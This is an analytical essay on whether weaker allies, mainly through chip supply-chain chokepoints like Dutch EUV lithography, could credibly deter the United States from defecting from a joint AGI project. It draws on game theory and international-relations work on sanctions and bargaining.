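# Can weaker partners credibly punish the leading compute power in a joint AGI project?

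## What is a joint AGI project, and who could punish whom?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people do. In a joint AGI project, several governments would together fund and oversee the development of such a system. No such project exists yet. Private companies, most of them American, do the leading work in AI. The idea of a joint project comes mainly from researchers who worry about what a single company or government that built AGI alone might do with it.

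The researchers William MacAskill and Haydn Belfield have proposed joint AGI projects centred on the United States, which has most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. That would make the United States the project's leader and the member that could most easily take the results for itself. Its partners each have far less compute, so if the leader broke the agreement, they would have to punish it in some other way. Their options depend on what else they control.

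### Intelsat for AGI, and an F-35 for AI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher MacAskill, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for AGI, published the paper. Under the plan, the United States would run the project day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions. MacAskill expects many of his specifics to be wrong and does not plan to take the work further, but he has drafted a treaty, which makes his plan easier to examine than most.

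Nine countries would found the project. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share secret intelligence as the Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because the world cannot make advanced chips without them. MacAskill writes that they "have hard power when it comes to AI development".

MacAskill leaves Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, off the list to improve the chances that China will join later. China is not a founder either, because he presumes Washington would refuse. Taiwan could still buy in as an ordinary member under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds that Taiwan might get its stake at a discount in exchange for providing chip factories.

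Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models (the most capable of their time) on their own, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but a short list of major decisions would need wider consent. MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get Washington to join. In return, every member, including the United States, would need the project's permission to train frontier models outside it, and half of the project's compute would be located outside the United States.

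Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as the chip designer Nvidia. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and in which allies pay in and receive tiered access. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. He thinks the members are unlikely to vote on decisions. Washington would notify or consult the others and then decide, and the allies would rely for protection on the terms they negotiated before joining and on their freedom to leave. Belfield counts Taiwan among the members, which matters a good deal for what the partners could threaten.

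### What defection would look like

Defection means a member's breach of the project's agreement. In MacAskill's example, the project creates AGI and the United States then takes full control of the data centres. In Belfield's version, the United States would already hold the machines and have little left to seize, so defection would look more like a refusal to share. After the allies had paid, the United States would cut them off from the best systems or keep the benefits for itself.

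Belfield mentions a precedent for such treatment. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The United States kept both countries out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

Countries break all kinds of agreements, but they usually expect to need their partners again, which deters many of them. AGI could weaken this restraint by giving its owner a decisive advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer constrain it. This could happen through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster. A summary for Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that if the explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.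 MacAskill gives the example of software efficiency improving by five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, within a year. A government that expected to benefit from such a jump would worry little about losing next year's chip deliveries.

A government that expects a decisive advantage will be just as ready to defect even if it is wrong. MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very big deal, on the scale of electricity or the internet, than to foresee an intelligence explosion. Leaders with that view would expect to need foreign chips, customers and allies for years after defecting, so they would have more to lose from it.

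### The sticks

MacAskill lists the "sticks" that other countries could use to persuade the United States to join a project rather than build AGI alone.

1. The countries in the chip supply chain could refuse to sell the United States GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), extreme ultraviolet lithography machines (which print the finest chip patterns) or other essential equipment.
2. They could threaten to supply China instead.
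3. Partners could ban their citizens from working on AI projects based in the United States.
4. They could close their markets to AI and AI-related products.
5. Some could threaten cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or even war.
6. They could start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", after the venture through which France, Germany, Spain and Britain took on Boeing. Given enough time they could threaten to race ahead and cut corners on safety, or to sell their models to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and offer to use them only inside an international project.

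He concedes that many of these threats seem far outside what governments would do today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close and feared total disempowerment. He also argues that the threats "might not even need to be particularly credible", because the United States would give up so little by joining that it would still control nearly everything.

That last argument works for getting the leader to join, but not for keeping it from defecting later. Once AGI exists, a leader that keeps its word gives up sole control of it, which may be the largest prize any government has ever had within reach. A bluff that persuaded Washington to sign would not stop it from defecting then. MacAskill seems to see this, because for the period after AGI he relies on technical safeguards: kill switches in the data centres, and model weights (the numbers that make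 up a trained AI system) encrypted and split among the founders. He does not say whether the six sticks would still work against a member that had already signed.

Belfield has examined the sixth more closely. An allied project without the United States could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks this possibility gives the allies some leverage, but he calls such a project very much a second-best option. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence against China, and he doubts that they could replace that protection themselves or that Britain or France would provide it.

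### Who has the compute

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's possible decline as an AI power, states that Europe controls 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States 80%. These widely quoted figures are roughly right, but their accuracy depends on what one counts.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains that the 5% is an estimated share of the world's AI data-centre capacity, which was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The share is down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Gigawatts measure electricity, so they overstate the computing power of countries with less efficient chips. China's share is about 11% in gigawatts but only about 5% in "H100-equivalents", which express computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. The United States and Europe use the same hardware, so the choice of unit matters much less when comparing them.

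As a check, Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, used data on AI supercomputers from the research organisation Epoch AI, which cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Like *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the note sorts known machines by the country that hosts them. The newest estimate, dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records to track where chips have ended up since 2022 and adds the chips that China makes for itself.

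| Source | United States | China | Europe | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 | 80% | about 11% | 5% | AI compute in 2026; the Chinese and European shares are in gigawatts |
| Haag | 74% | 14% | 4.8% (EU only) | Known AI supercomputers by location, to July 2025 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | about 75% | about 15% | – | Known AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 |
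| Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% | – | Where AI chips have ended up since 2022 |

The European figure holds up, although Haag's covers only the EU while Europe 2031 also counts Britain and Norway. The American figure looks five to eight percentage points too high if it means chips on American soil, but it is easier to defend if it means chips owned by American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This estimate excludes smaller American owners, so the full American share must be higher and could well be 80%.

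Location and ownership give a government different kinds of control. The US government could send marshals to a data centre in Texas but not to one in Finland. If an American company owned the Finnish site, however, the US government could order the company to shut out its foreign customers. The Finnish government could cut the site's power. A partner that hosts American-owned machines can therefore stop them from running, but it probably could not keep using them for long if the US government objected.

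Cloud computing is just as lopsided. On an index of cloud capacity that Haag reproduces, the United States scores 100, China 35, the United Kingdom 18, Germany 16, and Canada and Japan between 8 and 10 each. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. A US government that wanted to take over frontier AI would therefore have to deal with only a few firms.

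AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable American AI models in 2025, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Europe's best-known developer, Mistral of France, relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and Microsoft's money. Investment is unlikely to close the gap soon. Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public funds for large AI data centres and hopes to attract at least €20 billion of private investment.

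### From design to data centre

By compute alone, then, the partners could not punish anyone. Their strength lies further back, in how companies make the chips.

The first step in making an AI chip is design, which American companies dominate. Nvidia designed the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The leading suppliers of specialised chip design software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American.

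A chip factory also needs specialized machines. The hardest to make is the lithography machine, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography and is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Advanced chips need EUV for their finest layers, while older machines using deep ultraviolet light (DUV) print the coarser ones. The mirrors inside an EUV machine come from Germany, which helps explain why MacAskill includes Germany among the founders. American and Japanese firms make most of the other tools, which lay down thin films, etch them and inspect the result.

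The factory also needs materials, above all silicon discs called wafers and a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, which takes the pattern. Japan leads in both, as *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned online chart, also indicates.

Fabrication turns the wafers into working processors. Taiwan dominates this step, and no other step except lithography is as concentrated in one country. Stanford HAI reports that one company, TSMC, fabricates almost all of the world's leading AI chips.

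Chipmakers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. HBM consists of memory chips stacked to deliver data quickly, and South Korea leads in it through SK Hynix and Samsung. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit. Most high-end AI chips use a packaging method called CoWoS, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treats as a scarce input alongside wafers and memory. TSMC does this work too, so packaging is another Taiwanese step. Server makers build the units into racks, most of which go to data centres in the United States.

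The United States dominates the first step and the last, and most of the steps in between belong to countries that Belfield would invite. MacAskill would invite most of them too, but his founders don't include Taiwan. His first proposed punishment includes refusing to sell GPUs. Taiwanese factories make those GPUs, using American designs. His eight partners could withhold lithography machines, materials and memory, which would deprive TSMC's factories and everyone else's of supplies. They could stop shipments of the processors themselves only if Taiwan joined them. Brookings points out that these same countries also rely on American processors, AI models and cloud services.

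None of these steps gives anyone control over chips that are already running. An embargo only limits growth, though growth has been fast enough to make that a serious threat in ordinary times. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace about 70% of all capacity is less than a year old. A leader planning to build AGI in three years' time could not do without new chips, but one that had just built it and had the machines to run it might decide that it could.

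## What makes a weaker partner's threat credible?

Whether the threat of an embargo or other punishment would keep a leader to its agreement depends on three separate questions. Can the partner hurt the leader? Would it choose to, given what it would lose itself? Does the leader believe it would?

A weaker partner may be able to carry out a threat without being willing to, and it may be willing without being believed. The Dutch government could refuse to let ASML ship EUV machines to American customers, but it might not, because the Netherlands would lose a great deal of business and would probably suffer American retaliation. Even if the Dutch government were fully prepared to do so, its threat would not deter Washington if Washington thought it was bluffing.

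### A game in two stages

A simple game connects the three questions. The leader first decides whether to defect. If it does, the partner decides whether to punish it.

Let *G* be what the leader gains by defecting, *L* what it loses if the partner punishes it, and *p* the probability, in the leader's eyes, that the punishment will come. The leader defects if

*G* > *pL*

By the time the partner moves, the defection has already happened. Punishment can no longer prevent it and can only hope to reverse it. Let *v* be the value to the partner of restoring the agreement, *q* the chance that punishment would restore it, *c* the partner's own lost trade, and *r* the harm from the leader's retaliation. The partner punishes only if

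*qv* > *c* + *r*

As an invented example, suppose *G* is 60 and *L* is 100. The leader keeps the agreement only if it puts the chance of punishment above 0.6. Suppose also that restoring the agreement is worth 80 to the partner, punishment has a one in four chance of restoring it, and the partner would lose 15 in trade and 20 through retaliation. By punishing, the partner would gain an expected 20 and lose 35, so it does not punish. A leader that knows these numbers will expect this and defect, even though the partner could have made it lose far more than it gained.

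If the chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.6, the expected gain from punishing is 48, while the partner still loses 35 by doing it. The partner would now go through with the punishment, and a leader that knew this would not defect. The partner's ability to hurt the leader is unchanged, but it now has enough reason to use it.

A leader that knew all the partner's numbers would know whether the partner would punish, so *p* would be either 0 or 1. It falls in between when the leader is unsure. If the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that the partner has confidence in its punishment (*q* = 0.6) and a 30% chance that it does not (*q* = 0.25), then *p* is 0.7, and the leader keeps the agreement. Partners therefore have some reason to publish their calculations only when the true numbers are good. Washington can work this out too, so it would be suspicious of a partner that published nothing.

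### Higher stakes on both sides

MacAskill says in Forethought's plan that fear of disempowerment would make governments bolder. In the game, this means a higher *v*, because the partner would be fighting for its ability to govern itself, and a year's lost trade would seem small by comparison. If *v* is 400 instead of 80 and nothing else changes, punishing brings an expected 100 against a cost of 35, which makes the partner's previously unbelievable threat quite credible.

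But the same prospect also raises *G*. MacAskill expects that an American elite that foresaw an intelligence explosion would give up much more to join a project, because it would expect much larger gains. Presumably the same elite would also give up more to break one. Much then depends on who expects a decisive advantage. The table again uses invented numbers, with *q* at 0.25 throughout, and assumes that each side knows the other's numbers.

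| Who expects a decisive advantage | *G* | *L* | *qv* | *c* + *r* | Does the partner punish? | Does the leader defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 100 | 20 | 35 | No | Yes |
| Only the partner | 60 | 100 | 100 | 35 | Yes | No |
| Only the leader | 500 | 100 | 20 | 35 | No | Yes |
| Both | 500 | 100 | 100 | 35 | Yes | Yes, and it accepts the punishment |

When both sides expect a decisive advantage, the partner's threat is fully credible but still fails, because no value of *p* can deter a leader whose prize is larger than its loss. A partner that understood this would also lower its estimate of *q*, since a leader that defected knowing it would be punished is unlikely to change its mind when the punishment arrives. At *q* = 0.05, punishing is again worth only 20, so the partner gives in.

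MacAskill's argument works best when the partners take AGI more seriously than the US government does. That could be true for a while, but it seems unlikely to last. American companies do most of the leading work, so the US government would probably learn of an approaching breakthrough before its allies did.

Having AGI could also lower *L*. A leader that used AGI for research would need fewer foreign researchers and might get more from its existing chips. Exports to its partners would matter less if its economy was about to grow very quickly.

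Punishment can keep pace with the size of the prize only if it takes the prize away. Suppose a punishment imposes an ordinary loss of 100 on the leader and also has a chance *d* of denying the leader its gain, *G*. The expected loss is then 100 + *dG*. If *G* is 500, a punishment that is certain to be carried out deters the leader only if *d* is above 0.8. Tariffs and boycotts would have a *d* close to zero. A chip embargo might have a high *d* while the leader was still short of AGI, but a much lower one afterwards. This is a strong argument for making threats early, and for punishments that would stop the machines themselves.

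One round of the game cannot show how a decisive advantage affects the value of future dealings. According to Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the neoliberal school of international relations relies heavily on such dealings, holding that economic ties encourage cooperation by making defection costly.

Suppose cooperation earns the leader 10 a year, and it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. All its future cooperation is then worth 90 (10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1), more than the 60 it could gain by defecting. If the leader also sees only an even chance each year that it will still need its partners, the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the same future is worth about 8, far less than the 60. A shorter expected future also weakens the partner's incentive to punish. In ordinary diplomacy, a government may punish at a loss so that others believe its next threat, but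 it has little reason to do so if it doesn't expect to make another.

### When the demands are small

MacAskill also claims that the threats need not be very credible if partners ask for little. In the game, this is correct for the leader's own decision. If the United States would lose only 5 by joining a project and 100 by being punished, a 5% chance of punishment is enough to make joining worthwhile. Very large threats can work even when hardly anyone believes them, because a 1% chance of losing 10,000 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 100.

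But a partner that asks for little usually stands to gain little, so it has less reason to punish a refusal. If membership on American terms is worth 10 to a partner, it will not give up 35 to get it, even if success is guaranteed. A well-informed leader would then put *p* at zero, which is below 5%.

MacAskill could answer that the leader gives up little under his proposed terms, while the partners gain a lot. If Washington never wanted to release a model alone, it would lose very little by accepting a rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to a release. The rule could still be worth a great deal to a country that fears being at Washington's mercy. This is a good answer as long as American leaders see AI as an important but ordinary technology. If they came to expect a decisive advantage from it, *G* could rise from 5 to 500 under the same treaty.

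### Dependence and influence

The usual reason given for why a weaker country could influence the United States is that the United States depends on what it supplies, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether this kind of dependence gives political power, mostly with the strong country in mind.

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) described an "influence effect": a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partner more than itself, and use this to get its way. According to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, the book was almost forgotten but is now seen as the founding text of "geoeconomics". Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in eastern Europe. He thought this power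 could arise without any deliberate policy, through ordinary trade between big and small countries, or between rich and poor ones.

By Hirschman's reasoning, the United States would have influence over each of its partners, because each needs American trade more than the United States needs that partner's. The partners hope that a few goods are exceptions. Although the Netherlands depends on the United States for very many things, it is the only supplier of one machine that the United States needs.

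Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, argues that unequal dependence does not give influence. In his analysis, a government gets a political concession only by trading economic benefits for it, and only when that trade leaves both sides better off than a bargain about economic benefits alone. Whether such a trade exists is unrelated to which side depends more on the other.

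Suppose trade in lithography machines creates gains of 100, and the seller has already used its bargaining power to win 70 of them through a high price. If it also wants a political promise from the buyer, it has to give something back. If the promise costs the buyer 10 and is worth 30 to the seller, the seller can cut its price by 20, which leaves each side 10 better off. If the promise costs the buyer 500, no discount on the machines could make up for it.

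Wagner adds that a large state whose tariffs already extract as much as possible cannot also use its trade for political influence. But ASML could charge much higher margins than it does, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay by a former head of policy work at the UK AI Security Institute. The Netherlands may therefore be able to trade that forgone profit for political terms, although its government would first have to persuade the company. This might help bring the United States into a project, but it would not outweigh the value of sole control of AGI.

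Wagner also notes that impatience weakens a bargainer, and that the side that needs the other less can be the more impatient one. This might be true of a leader racing China to AGI. It could do without any one partner in the long run, but it might worry more about a six-month delay than about the long run. Wagner's model assumes that both sides know everything relevant about each other, so it leaves out bluffing and doubt, on which much of a weak partner's chance of success depends.

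In 2019, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks with their idea of "weaponized interdependence". They argued that a few hubs carry much of the world's money and information, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. A small country that hosts an important hub could use this power, but only if it also has authority over the hub. geopolx's *Weaponized Interdependence*, an unsigned explainer, gives the example of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Hosting SWIFT's headquarters did not make Belgium a financial great power, and the United States has enough influence over SWIFT that Iranian banks lost access after American nuclear sanctions. The Netherlands hosts ASML, but ASML's machines contain American technology, which raises the same doubt about who controls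 them.

### Why allies rarely threaten each other

The partners in a joint AGI project would be American allies, and allies use economic threats differently from enemies. Drezner explains the difference with two variables. One is the gap between how much a deadlock would hurt the target and how much it would hurt the "sender", the country making the threat. The other is how much future conflict the two expect. A target that expects many more disputes fears that giving in now will weaken it in later ones. An ally worries less about this and more about the immediate harm.

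| | Little future conflict expected | Much future conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Costs are closer together | No threat | Minor concessions |

Drezner begins with two cases from the early 1990s in which a milder threat to an ally achieved more than a severe one against an enemy. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet Iraq kept Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out. When the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new settlements in the occupied territories, the Israeli government lost an election, and its successor agreed to a settlement freeze.

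In both cases the stronger side was doing the coercing, so they offer the partners little encouragement. In Drezner's scheme, an ally makes threats only if its own costs are small and the target's are large. A partner that threatened the United States would usually face large costs and impose small ones, so the scheme implies that in most disputes within a project the partner would never make the threat.

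A defection would move the two sides from the left of the table towards the right. Partners that had just watched the leader seize the project would expect more conflict and be more willing to punish. The leader would also expect more conflict, so it would be less willing to hand anything back, and punishment would be less likely to succeed.

A penalty can cost the sender almost nothing. Under William Nordhaus's 2015 proposal for a "climate club", members would cut their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries outside the club. A tariff by a very large bloc costs it little and may even make it richer, because foreign exporters cut their prices to keep such a big market. Both *c* and *r* are then small, so the club's threat is credible. A small country's tariff on American goods doesn't lower American prices in this way, so its own consumers pay most of it, and the country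 it provokes is its largest customer or its protector, often both. Weaker partners would have the club's advantage only if many of them acted as one bloc, and some might leave the punishing to others.

There are few examples of allies punishing Washington severely, but this is weaker evidence against the partners' credibility than it looks. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that a target which would rather concede than suffer sanctions will tend to concede before they start. Most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, and the sanctions that governments actually impose will mostly be ones that fail. Likewise, a leader in the game that believes the threat does not defect, so the partners never carry out the punishment.

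### Threats that leave something to chance

A weaker partner may be able to make a threat credible even if it expects to lose more than it gains by punishing. Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats this as the normal situation, since carrying out a threat usually hurts both sides. The threatener has to show that it would have no choice but to carry out the threat, or arrange a penalty for itself that would make backing down even worse. His example of having no choice is the American troops in Europe during the Cold War. Their acknowledged purpose was to convince Moscow that an attack would bring the United States into the war whether Americans wanted it or not.

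In the game, a penalty for backing down adds a term, *k*, and the partner punishes if *qv* + *k* > *c* + *r*. In the first worked example, where punishing was worth 20 and cost 35, any *k* above 15 is enough. A law requiring the government to stop exports after a breach might create this penalty, because ministers would have to break or repeal the law in public to back down. Voters could also create it. Drezner reports that a large literature explains even ineffective sanctions by the pressure on democratic leaders to "do something". Critics of sanctions normally cite this pressure as a fault, but it helps a weak partner sound determined.

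Expensive preparations are also more convincing than speeches, because a government that is bluffing will not want to spend much on its bluff. If a partner paid to move its hospitals and ministries off American cloud services, it would lower *r* and show Washington that it was seriously considering a break. Washington might respond by preparing as well.

Schelling's best-known answer is to threaten a risk of disaster, which is credible because the threatener doesn't fully control whether the disaster happens. Someone who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both" is hard to believe. But if he starts rocking the boat, the other person has to take him seriously, because it might tip over whether he means it to or not. Schelling applies this to limited war between nuclear powers, where neither side would choose total destruction but both know the war could escalate beyond their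 control.

He also calculates how large the risk has to be. In his example, the target gains 1 if it defies the threat and goes unpunished, and loses *X* if it is punished. The threat works if the chance of punishment is above 1/(1 + *X*). This is the leader's condition from the start of this section, with *G* equal to 1 and *L* equal to 1 + *X*.

Threatening much more than that is risky because the target may turn out to be one of the few that would rather take the punishment than comply, such as a leader that secretly expects an intelligence explosion. A partner that had committed to a total embargo would then have to impose it without gaining compliance, while one that had committed only to a serious risk of an embargo might not have to impose one.

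A partner might rock the boat by suspending a few deliveries and leaving its parliament and the financial markets to determine what happened next. Neither government could be sure of stopping the dispute once investors began to sell and politicians had made promises to voters. Dylan writes that throttling or stopping EUV deliveries "would entail mutually assured destruction at best", and counts this against the Dutch threat. Schelling would not have dismissed the threat for that reason, because he developed the idea of rocking the boat for situations in which both sides could be destroyed.

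But his method fits the partners less well than it fitted the superpowers. In the rowing boat both people drown, whereas a trade war with the United States would do the Netherlands much more harm in proportion to its size. Dylan also argues that Washington has escalation dominance, meaning that it could win each further round of retaliation. Washington could therefore tolerate the risk for longer.

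The method also needs time, and the partners might have very little after a defection. Schelling imagines a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the target fails to comply. Over eight weeks, that adds up to just under 8%. If a leader expected a decisive advantage in two months, it might well accept that risk.

Schelling also argues that it is easier to stop someone from acting than to make them undo what they have done, which counts against punishment after the fact. If one driver has parked across a road, a second driver who wants him to move has to threaten to cause a crash. A partner is in the second driver's position once the leader has seized the data centres, because it must start the harm itself and keep it up until the leader gives way. An arrangement under which the machines stopped unless the partners kept approving their use would put the leader in that position instead.

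### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan proposes a more practical test. The conclusions come from interviews with former American and Dutch officials about export controls on ASML, in which no former American official named fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for restraint. To have meaningful leverage, a middle power must meet all of these conditions:

1. It controls a chokepoint asset that leading powers cannot easily replace.
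2. Losing access to that asset would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. It can withstand the leading power's escalation, in the same field or in others, at least for a relevant period.

The comparison of losses does not follow from the game. The leader compares its loss with its own prize, and the partner compares its loss with its own stake, so neither has reason to care whose loss is larger. In the first worked example, the leader loses 100 from punishment and the partner loses 35. This easily meets the condition, but the partner still gives in.

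Conversely, a partner can deter the leader even when punishment would hurt the partner more. Suppose the partner would lose 120 by punishing and the leader would lose only 100, but the partner values the agreement at 400 and puts the chance of restoring it at 0.4. The expected benefit of punishing is 160, which exceeds the partner's loss, so the partner would punish. If the leader would gain 60 by defecting, it will see that defection would leave it worse off.

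Dylan's condition, that the leader must lose more than the partner, is still a reasonable rule of thumb for ordinary disputes. Deterrence requires the leader's loss to exceed its prize and the partner's stake to exceed its own loss, so if the partner has no more at stake than the leader, the leader must lose more than the partner. Most quarrels about tariffs or export licences are probably like this, since one side gains roughly what the other gives up. The rule fails when a small country fears for its independence and the leader sees only a commercial advantage. A weak partner's threat is most credible in that case, but the condition would wrongly rule it out.

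The ability to withstand escalation does much better on the test. The game represents it as a single number, *r*, but the real problem is harder because the leader can choose the size and place of its response. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj thinks the Netherlands may well have the stronger hand in lithography but is "outgunned" once finance, cloud computing and American military protection come into the dispute. Some of those responses would also hurt the United States, so the partner should discount the ones that Washington would not want to carry out. But a partner's willingness to suffer for its independence does not help if its banks or air defences fail within weeks.

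guywj compares a chokepoint to a bee sting, which works only once. A country that cuts off its customers pushes them to find substitutes, and merely threatening them can have the same effect. This raises *c*, since the partner loses future sales as well as present ones, and makes governments reluctant to cut off supply in everyday disputes. It matters less for AGI, because a government that expects to lose its independence has no reason to save the chokepoint for later. But years of loud threats before that point could give the leader time to build its own supply.

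Dylan's requirement that the asset be hard to replace is also too weak for a joint AGI project, since an embargo on even an irreplaceable machine could take effect too late. The partners need to control goods that the leader would run short of before it could turn its existing compute into a decisive advantage, and some goods in the chip supply chain would run out much sooner than others.

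## Which parts of the chip supply chain could partners withhold?

An embargo stops deliveries of new chips, but the leader can keep using the chips it has already installed unless someone switches them off, seizes them or destroys them. The harm therefore depends on how much the leader's compute would otherwise have grown and how soon deliveries actually stop.

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and would otherwise double it every year. It needs 100 new units in the first year and 200 in the second. If the partners stopped all deliveries of finished chips tomorrow, the leader would have 100 units after two years instead of 400.

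A ban on new lithography machines works more slowly. A factory needs months to install and test a machine, and ASML's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the time from bare wafer to finished chips at up to six months. The table below assumes the missing machines would have started to yield chips after one year, so the first year's chips arrive in full and later deliveries stay at 100 units a year. The next row assumes ASML also stops maintaining the machines already in use, and the factories' output falls to 75 units in the first year, 25 in the second and nothing in the third. All the numbers in the table are invented.

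| What the partners stop | Leader's compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| New lithography machines | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| New machines and servicing | 175 | 200 | 200 |
| All finished chips | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After a year, the ban on machines has made no difference, but the ban on chips has left the leader with half the compute it expected. At the actual growth rate, which Stanford HAI reports as 3.3-fold a year, two years of a full chip embargo would leave the leader with 100 units instead of about 1,090.

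The example probably overstates what a ban on machines would do. The advanced factories outside China also make processors for phones, cars and ordinary computers, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. They could switch some of that capacity to AI, and newer designs get more computing out of each wafer. However, the example leaves out processors that break down, which a leader under a long embargo could not replace.

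### Lithography machines

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, and it directs that light with mirrors because glass lenses would absorb it. Dylan notes that the German company Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors and that another German company, TRUMPF, supplies the laser. Germany could therefore stop the production of new machines, just as the Netherlands could.

The United States has no substitute for ASML's EUV machines. *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026), an article in the Austrian magazine trend, reports estimates that ASML has 94% of the market for lithography machines of all kinds. Its only competitor in the most advanced type of DUV machine is Nikon of Japan.

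Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) estimate in *Technological Chokepoints*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that replacing EUV would take years, because a rival would need engineering skills that ASML and its suppliers have built up over decades. ASML's chief executive has said that China is ten to fifteen years behind, according to *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* in Tom's Hardware. The United States would start from a better position because ASML builds the light source in California, but it would still have to learn to make the mirrors. Canon has tried to do without EUV by stamping patterns onto the wafer, but it has not yet stopped the stamps from degrading.

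ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025. It planned to build about 65 of the standard model in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% for 2027, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply* gives ASML's 2022 estimate that a modern processor factory needs 9 to 18 such machines, so the output planned for 2026 would equip only four to seven factories. Customers wait more than a year for delivery after ordering, as the Swiss site cash.ch's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an* reports, so a chipmaker that lost its place in the queue could not quickly recover.

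A Dutch ban on selling these machines to the United States, the obvious punishment for an American defection, would leave American AI companies mostly unaffected, because they get their processors from Taiwan and most of their memory from South Korea, where the machines are. In the third quarter of 2026, Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales, South Korea for 31%, China for 23% and the United States for 13%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A ban would hurt Intel, Micron and the factories that TSMC is building in Arizona, but Nvidia's orders in Taiwan would go ahead.

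Such a ban would at least cost little. ASML's *Tax Report 2025* shows that the United States accounted for €4.1 billion of the company's €32.7 billion in sales that year. ASML might lose less than that, because JPMorgan's analyst thinks its EUV machines for 2027 have already sold out, and other customers would buy the ones that Intel could not.

To reach the chips that American AI companies use, the Dutch government would also have to stop sales to Taiwan and South Korea, which together bought 63% of ASML's equipment in that quarter. Sim and colleagues think that cutting off even one of ASML's few main markets would probably cause the company to collapse. The Dutch state would lose money too. ASML paid €1.15 billion of income tax in the Netherlands in 2025, and Dylan reports that it spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU. The Dutch government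 therefore can't afford a ban broad enough to cut off American AI companies' chips.

The Netherlands could try to avoid this choice by selling to TSMC on the condition that TSMC does not ship AI processors to the United States. If TSMC agreed, the Netherlands would lose little. But TSMC would have to give up its best customers to keep its supplier, and the Taiwanese government would have to accept a Dutch veto over its most important industry. Either seems unlikely to agree unless it already wanted to punish the United States.

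### Servicing and spare parts

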